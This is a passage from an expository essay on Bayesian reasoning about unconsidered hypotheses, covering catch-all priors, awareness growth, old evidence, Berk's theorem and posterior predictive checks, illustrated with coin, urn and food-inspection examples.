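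Lindley's answer deals with Bartlett's charge, although it leaves open how much of ε a new hypothesis should receive. It is less convincing against Barnard's other complaint, about using the conditional probabilities. Suppose a statistician considers one set of alternatives and concludes that a penny has a one-third probability of being fair, then reaches the same figure for another penny using a different set. Lindley would bet at 2 to 1 in both cases. Barnard objected that this makes sense only if one knows that the truth is among the alternatives considered. E. S. Pearson joked that statisticians start out knowing that their probabilities are conditional and forget it by the time they reach the answer. I. J. Good suggested a conditional bet, which is off if the truth is not on the list, but people often have to act without the option of cancelling later.

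### A likelihood nobody can supply

The three candidate coins show how much depends on the missing number. Suppose the reasoner gives the three candidates 99% of the probability between them and the catch-all 1%, and the coin then lands heads 20 times in a row. Write q for the catch-all's prior, L for its likelihood and m for the predictive probability of the stated hypotheses, which is 0.0000125 here. By Bayes' rule, the catch-all's posterior is:

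q × L / [q × L + (1 − q) × m]

| What the catch-all is taken to predict | Likelihood of 20 heads | Posterior of the catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence is equally likely | 0.00000095 | 0.08% |
| Every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 0.048 | 97% |
| The coin always lands heads | 1 | 99.9% |

The same 20 tosses can leave the reasoner almost certain either that one of the three candidates is true or that none is, depending on the row of the table. The catch-all's prior matters much less. Raising it from 1% to 10% multiplies the catch-all's odds by 11, while moving from the first row to the second multiplies them by about 50,000.

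None of the three rows describes "none of the above". The first is the fair coin again, which was already on the list, and the second is a new hypothesis that the coin has an unknown bias. Anyone who assigns the catch-all a likelihood replaces it with a specific hypothesis.

Scientific theories have the same problem. The philosopher Michael Titelbaum gives the example of general relativity. If it is false, it is unclear what that implies about the result of any experiment. Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, calls the likelihood of the catch-all "utterly intractable", because working it out would mean predicting the future course of science. Some of the theories in the catch-all would make the evidence certain, but that doesn't determine their average likelihood.

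*Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) shows why ignoring the catch-all can lead to serious errors, even when its prior is very small. In the paper's example, someone has filled an urn with 10¹⁵ balls after tossing a fair coin to choose among 26 theories. Under theory A, which has a prior of one half, every ball has the letter A except for a single Z. Under theory B, which has a prior of one quarter, every ball has the letter B except for a single Z, and so on through the alphabet. Under theory Z, which has a prior of about 1 in 67 million, every ball has a Z.

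Suppose someone draws a ball and it is a Z. Theories A to Y all made a Z equally unlikely, so a reasoner who left out theory Z as too improbable to matter still gives theory A a probability of one half. Including theory Z lowers that probability to about 1 in 30 million. Fitelson and Thomason conclude that ignoring very implausible or unknown theories is safe only if one is certain that no unknown theory explains the observation, or if some known theory made it reasonably likely.

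But every exact sequence of 20 tosses is improbable under every candidate coin, so a low likelihood alone doesn't make the catch-all a serious contender. The reasoner also needs some idea of how probable an unknown hypothesis would make the observed sequence.

Kriegler's *Updating and Testing Beliefs* (2007) estimates the best likelihood an unknown model could have by assuming that an accurate model would miss the data only by random noise. This estimate sets an upper limit on the catch-all's posterior. In a simulation, all the stated models predicted each value in a series from the one before, but the real process also depended on the value two steps back. An ordinary Bayesian became very confident of a wrong model, and more data only increased that confidence. With 5% reserved for unknown models, the upper limit rose to 100% within about 100 observations. The limit fell to zero almost immediately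 when one of the stated models was accurate.

A catch-all at 100% makes no predictions, but it is a sign that the analyst should look for new models. This sign is less reliable when the fit is only moderately bad. In one such case, the limit could fluctuate strongly for up to 4,000 observations. Kriegler also concedes that the method brings a conventional significance test into the Bayesian calculation "through the backdoor", since someone has to choose how much misfit to tolerate.

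### Reserving probability or leaving it out

Savage wanted the catch-all's prior to be very small, but the philosopher Abner Shimony argued in 1970 that scientists should make it fairly high. According to Salmon, Shimony argued from experience that science is difficult and that the theory that eventually succeeded was often one nobody had thought of when scientists were choosing among the others. Wenmackers and Romeijn add that Shimony advised against giving the catch-all any numerical prior.

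Shimony also wanted to protect the theories that people do propose. In *Vindication*, he defends a "tempering condition", which requires giving every seriously proposed hypothesis a prior high enough that it has a chance of being accepted by the end of the investigation. The philosopher Paul Teller complained that this leaves "seriously proposed" undefined. Shimony preferred to include any hypothesis proposed in circumstances that have led to good guesses before, and thought that more precision was unnecessary.

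Salmon's solution was to compare only stated theories with each other, leaving out the catch-all. The catch-all's prior and likelihood appear only in the predictive probability of the evidence, which cancels when one compares two stated theories. Salmon didn't count the catch-all among the competitors because he didn't regard it as a genuine theory.

The drawback is that scientists learn only which of the stated theories is ahead. In Salmon's own example from astronomy, Galileo saw Venus go through a wide range of phases, which had a likelihood of 1 under Copernicus's system and 0 under Ptolemy's. Comparing only those two systems would have settled the matter in Copernicus's favor. But astronomers could not detect the yearly shift in the positions of the stars that a moving Earth should cause. Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth,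 explained both the phases and the missing shift. Salmon considers it the best theory available until Newton, yet someone who compared only Copernicus and Ptolemy would have missed it.

The philosopher John Earman described the catch-all as a "well" of probability for theories that don't exist yet. When someone thinks of a new theory, it takes its prior from the well and the older theories keep theirs. Wenmackers and Romeijn report that Earman was dissatisfied with this, partly because later theories get smaller and smaller priors. If the well starts at 10% and each new theory takes half of what is left, the tenth theory gets about 0.01%, merely because it came tenth. Earman also thought that drawing on a well poorly described scientific revolutions, in which radically new theories appear.

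The first complaint is more serious for a reasoner who wants to keep using the same model for a long time. It suggests that the reserve can't be a fixed amount of probability that shrinks with each discovery. If new explanations keep turning up, that is evidence that more will follow, so perhaps the reserve should grow.

### Explanations that earlier scientists missed

Salmon gives an example of a time when, in hindsight, the catch-all deserved a high probability. In 1831 the physicist David Brewster pointed out that some gases absorb light of one precise colour but let through light of almost exactly the same colour. Neither of the two theories of the time, that light consists of waves or of particles, could explain this. The explanation came only with the overthrow of classical physics at the start of the 20th century.

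The philosopher Kyle Stanford turned such cases into a general argument in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). According to a review by Votsis, Stanford argues that scientists throughout history have failed to think of alternatives that the available evidence supported about as well as the theories they accepted. Later scientists thought of these alternatives and often accepted them. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably in the same position, so we should doubt that their most fundamental theories are true.

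Chakravartty (2007) replies in *What you don't know can't hurt you* that Stanford's argument has the same form as an older one, which infers from the failure of past theories that present ones will fail too. A good answer to the older argument would therefore also answer Stanford's. One such answer is to believe only the parts of a theory that account for its success, since these often survive when another theory replaces it. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* objects that nobody has defined precisely which unconceived alternatives are relevant, which makes it hard to count how often scientists have missed a relevant alternative.

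Stanford's history is a good reason to follow Shimony rather than Savage when asking what matter is ultimately made of, but a much weaker one when asking whether a coin is biased, because people have long experience of how coin tosses can be rigged. A sensible prior for the catch-all would depend on how often the right answer was missing from the original list in similar inquiries. The history doesn't provide the catch-all's likelihood, however. Stanford's alternatives fit the existing evidence about as well as the accepted theory did, so that evidence could not have revealed that they were missing.

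### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Reasoners may also fail to consider that they have made a mistake, and here it is possible to estimate the probability at least roughly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. This is really the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

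P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. There is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and even if it does, the catastrophe has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, a thousand times more than the report's estimate. The overall probability is just over one in a million, and it would be about the same if the report's estimate were one in a trillion.

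If the catastrophe happens after all, the same numbers give odds of about 1,000 to 1 that the argument was flawed, even though it had seemed 99.9% certain to be sound. A reasoner who sees something happen that was calculated to be nearly impossible should usually suspect the calculation.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Careful people make such mistakes too. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

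A safety study for a particle collider at Brookhaven put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that the study had used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate for the risk from colliders was even lower, under one in a trillion per year. So a flaw in the argument doesn't make the catastrophe likely, and the probability of catastrophe given a flaw, P(X | not A), may be very small.

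Ord and colleagues argue that when a report gives an extremely low probability and turns out to be flawed, the true probability is more likely to be higher than lower, because practically any other value is higher. This is right for a catastrophe, but not for every improbable event. Doubts about whether anyone shuffled a pack of cards properly raise the probability of perfect order, but not the probability of an arbitrarily chosen order, because the average probability over all orders stays the same.

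The formula still needs a value for P(X | not A), the probability of the catastrophe given "something else", and nobody can supply one. Ord and colleagues admit there is very little basis for choosing it, so for the Large Hadron Collider they instead calculate how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If society tolerated at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of destroying the Earth given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They see no good argument for a figure that low.

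Independent arguments can make the unknown term smaller. A 2008 study of black holes at the collider argued that they would decay, that if they didn't decay they would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that if they could shed it they would grow too slowly to matter. The conclusion fails only if all three arguments fail.

The chance of a mistake also sets a practical minimum for the catch-all's prior. Few people can honestly claim that their model has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving out something important. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the catch-all in the second row of the table would still reach 79% after 20 heads.

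### A prior over every computable hypothesis

The American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a more ambitious approach in the 1960s: put every computable hypothesis on the list from the start. Imagine a computer that can run any possible program, where each program is a string of zeros and ones and none is the beginning of another. A program that is n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each additional bit halves the weight. The prior probability of some data x is then:

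M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

Suppose the data come from a process whose probabilities a program could calculate. However long the data continue, their total surprisal under M exceeds their surprisal under the true process by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of the shortest program that describes the process. A reasoner with this prior would learn that a coin has two heads, or that a sequence alternates or repeats 011. It would seem to need a catch-all only if the world did something that no program can describe.

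Nobody can calculate M, because some programs run forever without producing any more output and no general method can identify them all. A real reasoner has to use an approximation, and for any approximation that a computer can carry out, there are sequences it never learns to predict. If a program predicts the next digit of a sequence of zeros and ones, a second program can run that predictor at each step and output whichever digit it rates less likely, or a zero if it rates both equally likely. The second program is simple, but the predictor never gives the correct next digit a probability above one half, no matter how much of the sequence it has seen. An opponent with a copy of the predictor could produce such a sequence in practice.

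The weights also depend on the choice of computer. Switching computers changes the length of every program by at most a fixed amount, which makes no difference in the long run. But that amount can be arbitrarily large, so a badly chosen computer can give the true hypothesis a prior too small for any realistic amount of evidence to overcome.

Solomonoff's guarantee also applies only to a reasoner outside the process it predicts, whereas real reasoners are part of the world. If one of them could use M exactly, the world would contain a process that no program can reproduce, so no hypothesis on the list would fully describe the world. A reasoner that uses a computable approximation avoids this problem, and a fairly short program might even describe its whole world, including the reasoner. But to get predictions from that program, the reasoner would have to simulate a world in which it is running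 the same simulation, and in general it can't finish before the events happen. It could then state the true hypothesis but not calculate its likelihood, which is the same problem Barnard had found with "something else".

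## How should beliefs change when a new explanation is thought of?

Keeping some probability for unknown explanations is only useful if the reasoner can give some of it to a new hypothesis when one comes up. Bayes' rule can't make this transfer, because it applies only when the reasoner learns that an event has happened to which the model already gave a probability. Thinking of a new hypothesis C is not such an event, because a model that gave a probability to "I will think of hypothesis C tomorrow" would already contain C.

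Philosophers and economists use the term *awareness growth* for coming to consider a new possibility. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, describes two ways in which a strict Bayesian fails to account for it. If the model contains every possible hypothesis from the start, no hypothesis can ever be new. If it contains only the hypotheses the reasoner has thought of, their probabilities already add up to one, so a new hypothesis must start at zero and stay there.

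### Taking probability from the catch-all

A reasoner can give a new hypothesis some of the probability it had assigned to the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the explanations it has thought of is true. Earman called this "shaving off". Suppose hypothesis A has a probability of 0.6, B has 0.3 and the catch-all has 0.1. The reasoner then sees something that would be almost impossible if either A or B were true, which leads it to think of a new hypothesis, C. It goes back to the probabilities it had before the observation, moves 0.04 from the catch-all to C, and only then applies Bayes' rule.

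| Hypothesis | Prior without C | Prior with C | Likelihood of the observation | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 in a million | 0.0000006 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4 in a million | 0.0000012 |
| C | – | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Catch-all | 0.1 | 0.06 | unknown | unknown |

Thinking of C leaves the odds between A and B at 2 to 1. The observation then changes them to 1 to 2, because it was four times as likely under B as under A. C is then about 33,000 times as probable as A and 17,000 times as probable as B, so if one of the three is true, it is almost certainly C.

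Without that assumption, C's probability depends on the rest of the catch-all, whose likelihood nobody knows. C's posterior would be 97% if the remaining unknown hypotheses gave the observation an average probability of 0.01, but only 25% if they made it certain.

Romanovskiy reports that Earman gave Einstein's special theory of relativity as an example of a scientific revolution that shaving off can't describe, because it took probability away from the rival theories of Lorentz and Abraham. But shaving off preserves only the older theories' priors. In the table, A and B lose almost all their probability once the reasoner applies the observation to all three hypotheses.

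### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn formalized shaving off in a theory they call *open-minded Bayesianism*. They treat a hypothesis as a set of probability distributions over the possible observations. For example, "the coin is fair" is a set with one member. The catch-all is the set of all distributions that no stated hypothesis covers, and since nobody has said how probable each of these is, the catch-all has no definite prior or likelihood. The reasoner still uses Bayes' rule to update on observations, but follows a second rule when a new hypothesis is proposed, which is to take it out of the catch-all and keep the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities the same.

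In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of the dishes are infected if the kitchen follows the rules and 20% if it doesn't. All five tests are positive, which had a probability of 1 in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and 1 in 3,125 for a careless one. If she thought the two equally likely beforehand, a careless kitchen is now more than three million times as probable as a careful one. But five positives would be rare even for a careless kitchen, and she starts to wonder whether her test strips were contaminated, which would make every test positive. With equal priors for all three hypotheses, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

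The theory comes in two versions. In the "vocal" version, the inspector writes symbols for the catch-all's unknown prior and likelihood. These symbols appear in the posterior of every listed hypothesis, so she can't calculate any of these posteriors, but she can calculate the ratio of any two because the symbols cancel. In the "silent" version, she doesn't mention the catch-all and states every probability on the assumption that one of her listed hypotheses is true. When she thinks of a new hypothesis, she widens the assumption to include it. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend the silent version for ordinary work and the vocal one when the list changes.

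Either way, as with Salmon's comparison of stated theories, the inspector learns only which hypothesis on her list is most plausible relative to the others. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation to leave room for new theories, but it is a serious one for someone who has to decide whether to close a restaurant. Romanovskiy describes a method by the philosopher Richard Bradley that has no catch-all and gives each hypothesis a definite posterior. But Bradley interprets these posteriors as relative plausibilities too, so they help the inspector less than they seem to.

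The figure of 3,125 also depends heavily on the equal priors. If the inspector had at first thought contaminated strips a thousand times less likely than a careless kitchen, they would now be only about three times as likely, and she should probably test the kitchen again with a new kit.

### Reverse Bayesianism

Economists reached a similar rule without a catch-all. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) studies how a decision-maker's beliefs should change as she discovers new possibilities. One example is Columbus, who could have listed shipwreck, turning back and reaching India as possible results of his voyage, but not the discovery of a new continent. Another is the French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever, a consequence the doctors hadn't conceived of.

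In the model of Karni and Vierø, the new possibility takes probability from all the old ones in proportion. If A had 2/3 and B had 1/3, and C now gets 4%, then A falls to 64% and B to 32%. This is Bayes' rule in reverse: when an observation eliminates a hypothesis, the survivors share its probability in proportion to what they already have. For any two of the old hypotheses, the rule is:

new P(A) / new P(B) = old P(A) / old P(B)

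Karni and Vierø derive it from axioms about choice. Roughly, the decision-maker's preferences between bets that concern only the old possibilities must stay the same.

A simple argument also supports the rule. Lindley described adding a hypothesis as "extending the conversation". Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, explain that when a researcher adds a model to a list, the predictive probability changes but cancels from the ratios between the other models. The argument assumes, however, that the new idea changes neither the likelihoods of the old hypotheses nor the ratios of their priors.

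### When the ratios should change

Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* gives examples in which that assumption fails. Your partner says she has to work late, and you then see her enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair now seems less probable relative to warm friendship, although you had already considered both.

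Suppose that before that evening you gave an affair a probability of 10% and friendship 90%. You thought that what you saw had a probability of 0.2 if they were having an affair and 0.001 if they were friends, so the posterior probability of an affair was 96%. Then you remember that friends plan parties, and you raise the likelihood under friendship to 0.02. The same calculation now gives 53%. The priors are the same, but what you saw is now weaker evidence of an affair because you consider it more likely if they are friends.

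A defender of reverse Bayesianism could split the episode into two steps, in which the ratios stay fixed when you think of the party and then change in a separate act of learning. Steele and Stefánsson reject this because nothing happens between the two steps that could justify the second. The calculation suggests a better defence, which is to apply the rule to the priors and then update on the old observations again.

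Their film example is harder to treat this way. You are wondering whether tonight's film at the local cinema is a thriller or a comedy, and it occurs to you that films differ in how difficult their language is. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and probably chose a film with easy language. Since you associate easy language with thrillers, a thriller now seems more likely. If we say that you already had evidence about the owner but had missed its relevance, it is hard to say which of your earlier probabilities were the priors you should keep.

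*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) presents a harder pair of cases. In one, you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give each of them a probability of 0.5 of being the singer. Then you realise that there might be another tenant. It seems natural to take probability equally from Bob and the landlord, which might leave them at 0.4 each and put the other tenant at 0.2. The probability that the singer is a tenant has then risen from 0.5 to 0.6.

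Suppose you are about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Heads and the lion each have a probability of 0.5. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Dividing the probability as before would give heads 0.4, the lion 0.4 and Stonehenge 0.2, so a fair coin would land tails 60% of the time. Heads should stay at 0.5, and Stonehenge should take its probability only from the lion.

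The two cases have the same structure and the same initial numbers, so no rule that uses only those numbers can give the right answer in both. Mahtani concludes that people have attitudes even to possibilities they aren't conscious of. You would be only mildly surprised to find another tenant in what looked like communal accommodation, but astonished to find one in a small flat you had visited many times. An account on which you had no attitude to the possibility of another tenant can't explain that difference.

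Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that a reasoner whose awareness grows first revises the set of possibilities and then extends its beliefs to the new set, and that a rule for the second stage needs a theory of the first. Pettigrew examines whether the standard arguments for updating on evidence also yield a rule for awareness growth, and rejects reverse Bayesianism. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relax the original model so that a discovery can also rule out some of the old possibilities. Romanovskiy keeps reverse Bayesianism as a default with exceptions, which seems right. The ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities should stay the same unless the reasoner can say how the new idea bears on those hypotheses.

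### Does Bayesianism need a new rule?

*The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) answers such problems by keeping orthodox Bayesianism and no longer treating the catch-all as defective. A Bayesian who gives a probability to a proposition must also give one to its negation. Someone who wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems therefore already has a probability for its being neither, even if they have never heard of short stories. When they hear of them, they divide "neither" into "short stories" and "something else". No old proposition disappears or changes its meaning. De Canson describes this growth in awareness as an increase in the power to make distinctions.

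The usual objection is that nobody can assign a probability to a proposition they can't describe. De Canson replies that we often know useful things about such propositions. If the person who gave you the book loves experimental literature, you have good reason to think it is neither a novel nor a book of poems. Conversely, a layperson who has heard the names of two theories in fundamental physics may understand them no better than "some other theory", but nobody would call those theories catch-alls.

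Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of everything outside the possibilities she can describe, though they concede that abstractness is a matter of degree. De Canson's examples show that one can sometimes reason about a catch-all's probability, but they don't provide the likelihood the inspector would need to calculate her posteriors.

Dividing old propositions helps with Mahtani's cases. The Stonehenge possibility was always one way for the coin to land tails, so its probability comes from tails. The other tenant was already included in "someone other than Bob or the landlord", so the tenant's probability comes from that proposition, or from both Bob and the landlord if you had forgotten to reserve any for other people. Before giving probability to a new hypothesis, one should therefore ask which old propositions already included it.

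### Evidence that is already known

In most of these stories the strange observation comes before the hypothesis that explains it. This leads to a problem that the philosopher Clark Glymour described in 1980. By the time the reasoner thinks of C, the observation E is no longer uncertain, so its probability is 1. It also has a probability of 1 given C, or given any other hypothesis that the reasoner thinks possible. Bayes' rule then gives:

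P(C | E) = P(C) × 1 / 1 = P(C)

So the observation that led the reasoner to C would give C no support. That can't be right, because Einstein's general theory of relativity gained support from an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades.

According to Wenmackers and Romeijn, the philosophers Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey answered that the scientist does learn something new, which is that the theory implies the old evidence. An ideal reasoner would have known this from the start, but real people have to work it out. Wenmackers and Romeijn are sympathetic, but they object that this answer assumes the theory already had a probability when the scientist made the discovery.

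They prefer to assign the prior retroactively. The reasoner asks how probable C would have been on the evidence available before E, and how probable C would have made E, then applies Bayes' rule as if E had just happened. Romanovskiy attributes a similar procedure to the philosopher Michael Strevens. Whenever awareness grows, the reasoner redraws the list of hypotheses, reassigns the priors, and conditions on all the old evidence.

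This procedure is reliable only if the retroactive prior is. If the reasoner gave C the table's prior of 0.04 because the observation had made C look plausible, the observation counts twice, once in the prior and once in the likelihood. Perhaps someone who had thought of C the day before the observation would have given it a prior of one in a million. C's posterior among the three hypotheses would then be 22% instead of 99.99%.

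A hypothesis built to fit the observation can lead to the same mistake in a less obvious way. Suppose an instrument with 1,000 possible readings shows a strange one, and the reasoner suspects that it is stuck. The reasoner might give "the instrument is stuck" a prior of 0.04, but under that hypothesis this reading has a probability of only 1 in 1,000. "The instrument is stuck at this reading" makes the reading certain, but its prior is only 0.00004, because the instrument could have stuck at any of the 1,000 readings. The prior times the likelihood is 0.00004 in both cases. Someone who combines the prior of the vague hypothesis with the likelihood of the precise one gets 0.04, which is 1,000 times too high.

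Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest basing retroactive priors on objective information such as base rates. The inspector could find out how often test kits of this make are contaminated, a figure that doesn't depend on her five dishes. They also mention choosing a posterior for the new hypothesis and working backwards to the prior that would have produced it. This seems much riskier, because it can justify almost any posterior. In their account, the inspector needs no more dishes once she has thought of the contaminated strips, but she could still dip a strip in sterile water. A positive result would be evidence that played no part in suggesting the hypothesis.

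### Waiting for a surprise

Sempere's *Just-in-time Bayesianism* (2023) proposes that the reasoner start with a few hypotheses, search for more only when these predict badly, and then recalculate all the past updates with the longer list. The reasoner doesn't reserve any probability beforehand for hypotheses not yet thought of. Sempere's reason is that nobody can keep in mind every hypothesis about a war or the future of technology. The name comes from just-in-time compilation, which translates a program into machine code while it runs instead of in advance.

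In one of Sempere's examples, a dog bites a man whose only hypothesis is that dogs are fine. People tell him it was a freak accident, but he also starts to consider that they are lying and that dogs bite at some unknown rate. If he estimates that rate only from his own experience, using a standard formula called Laplace's law, the probability of a bite at the next encounter is 2/(n + 2) after one bite in n encounters. That is 67% after the first encounter and still 2% after 98. He may avoid dogs from then on and so never find out that he was wrong.

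The man's conclusion depends heavily on the prior he gives the new hypothesis after the bite. Suppose the probability of a bite is 1 in 10,000 if dogs are fine and one half if every biting rate is equally likely. If his prior for the new hypothesis is one in a thousand, he should now favor it by 5 to 1, but if it is one in a million, he should remain more than 99% sure that dogs are fine. Sempere acknowledges that Bayes' rule doesn't determine this prior and that the proposal doesn't explain how to find new hypotheses.

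A reasoner who waits until a new explanation is thought of before giving it any probability never needs a likelihood for "something else", but is overconfident in the meantime. Romanovskiy reports Strevens's argument that someone whose listed theories have all the probability is committed to betting at terrible odds that no plausible new theory will turn up. Romanovskiy replies that offering such a bet would make the person think of the possibility and refuse. But people often make such bets without anyone pointing it out. For example, an inspector who closes a restaurant after five positive tests is betting that her test strips were clean.

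As with the three candidate coins, a reasoner with a wrong model may never be strikingly surprised. Sempere imagines a coin that is fair and a reasoner who thinks it lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two hypotheses are still equally probable, and the average surprisal under either is only 1.085 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit under the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

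Reserving probability beforehand helps with the retroactive priors, because the reasoner chooses the size of the reserve before knowing what it will have to explain. But a general reserve of 0.1 does little to restrain C when the observation favors C over A and B by a factor of 250,000. Reserving separate amounts for kinds of explanation whose frequency is known from experience, such as faulty test kits, would be more useful, and the reasoner could work out the details only when something strange happens. Steele and Stefánsson describe a similar proposal by Leah Henderson and colleagues, in which specific theories can be added later to a fixed hierarchy of abstract hypotheses. Steele and Stefánsson object that such a hierarchy limits what the reasoner can later think of, so some probability would still have to go to a catch-all.

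The reasoner also needs to know when to start searching for a new explanation. Sempere doesn't specify how badly a model must predict before the search should start, and Wenmackers and Romeijn leave the decision outside their theory. A low predictive probability alone isn't enough reason to search, because ordinary long sequences of coin tosses have one too.

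## How do statisticians find out that all their models are wrong, and how do they update then?

Berk's theorem of 1966 describes how a reasoner who never checks a model can become certain of a wrong answer. Suppose the observations come from a process that isn't among the candidates. Under fairly mild conditions, the posterior then concentrates on the candidate nearest to that process in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the process gives an outcome x the probability q(x) and the candidate gives it p(x), the divergence is:

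D = sum over x of q(x) × log [q(x) / p(x)]

With logarithms to base 2, D is the average extra surprisal per observation that results from predicting with the candidate instead of the true process. With natural logarithms, it also determines how fast the candidate loses ground. As Gelman and Shalizi (2010) explain in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, a candidate's posterior after n observations is roughly proportional to:

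prior × e^(−n × (D − D_min))

Here D_min is the smallest divergence of any candidate. The posterior of every candidate with a larger divergence shrinks exponentially, even if the best candidate fits badly. For the two-headed coin, the divergence is 0.74 bits for the candidate 0.6, 1 bit for 0.5 and 1.32 bits for 0.4, which is why the reasoner with those three candidates settled on 0.6.

Two candidates can also be equally near. Suppose a coin is fair, but the reasoner considers only a 0.4 and a 0.6 chance of heads and thinks them equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The natural logarithm of the odds is therefore:

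(heads − tails) × ln 1.5 = (heads − tails) × 0.405

Suppose a reasoner considers only two values for a coin's probability of heads, 0.4 and 0.6, and starts out thinking them equally likely, but the coin is fair. In 10,000 tosses, the difference between the numbers of heads and tails has a standard deviation of 100, and a typical difference of that size gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 for one value over the other. In roughly 91% of such experiments, the reasoner ends up more than 99% sure of one of the two values. Chance decides which one, and both are equally wrong. After 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails, for example, the reasoner is practically certain of 0.6, although the same tosses favor a fair coin over 0.6 by a factor of about 10⁸⁰.

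More tosses don't make the reasoner settle on one candidate, because the lead of heads over tails keeps returning to zero. The reasoner becomes nearly certain of one candidate, then of the other, and back again, with ever longer waits in between. Gelman and Shalizi credit Berk with this result too.

According to Gelman and Shalizi, the nearest candidate may also have badly wrong values for the quantities a scientist cares about, and it may not even give the best predictions. The theorem holds only under certain conditions. Kleijn and van der Vaart extended it to very large families of models in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*. But Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin give examples in which the usual assumptions are too weak to guarantee its conclusion, in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013). *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified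 Models* (2019) considers learners whose own actions affect what they observe. Which candidate is nearest then depends on how the learner behaves, so Berk's conclusion is useful only if the behavior settles down, which doesn't always happen.

### Comparing real data with simulated data

The total number of heads in the example is surprising, even though no single toss is. Someone who is certain that the probability of heads is 0.6 expects about 6,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of 49, so 5,050 heads is 19 standard deviations too low. Updating by Bayes' rule does not involve comparing the observed total with the expected one.

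In 1980 the statistician George Box recommended making it routinely. His *prior predictive check* works like this:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random, using the priors as probabilities.
2. Simulate a data set from that hypothesis, of the same size as the real one.
3. Calculate a summary T of the simulated data, chosen so that large values indicate a poor fit.
4. Repeat this many times, and count how often the simulated T is at least as large as the real one.

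The resulting fraction is a p-value. If it is very small, the model hardly ever produces data as extreme as the real data. Donald Rubin described a second version in 1984, and Gelman, Meng and Stern developed it in the 1990s. This *posterior predictive check* differs only in the first step, where the hypothesis comes from the posterior instead of the prior. If y is the real data set and y′ a simulated one, the two checks use these probabilities:

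prior check: P(y′) = sum over H of P(y′ | H) × P(H)

posterior check: P(y′ | y) = sum over H of P(y′ | H) × P(H | y)

The same model can pass one check and fail another, depending on the summary T, as Lindley's example of a strictly alternating sequence shows. If the sequence is 20 tosses long, it has ten heads and 19 switches between heads and tails, the most possible. A model that treats the tosses as independent and starts with every chance of heads equally likely has a posterior centred on one half, which gives no sign of a problem. The check finds no problem either if T is the distance between the number of heads and ten. But the model fails if T is the number of switches, because simulations from the posterior contain 19 switches only about once in 730,000 attempts, and simulations from the prior about once in 1.9 million.

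The weakness of the posterior check is that it uses the data twice, first to fit the model and then to test it. Suppose the candidate chances of heads are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, all equally likely, and a coin lands heads 20 times in a row. This run has a probability of 3% in the prior check but 12% in the posterior check, because the same 20 heads have already moved almost all the probability to 0.9. An analyst who rejects models at the usual 5% level would reject this one after the prior check but keep it after the posterior check.

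The statisticians M. J. Bayarri and James Berger, the best-known critics of this double use, proposed removing the information in T from the posterior before simulating. Gelman and Shalizi describe the dispute as one about power, meaning whether posterior checks detect faulty models often enough. They reply that the p-value is a valid posterior probability within the model, and that in practice they learn more from graphs than from p-values. They add that all sides agree such a check can reject a Bayesian model without any specific alternative.

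Statisticians can also avoid using the data twice by fitting the model to one part and checking it against the rest, but this leaves less data for each step. Double use matters much less when T measures something that fitting can't adjust. Independent tosses don't tend to alternate, whatever the chance of heads, so the number of switches reveals the model's failure in either version of the check. The prior check also avoids double use, but its result depends heavily on the prior, which statisticians often choose partly for mathematical convenience.

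### Can a model fail without a rival?

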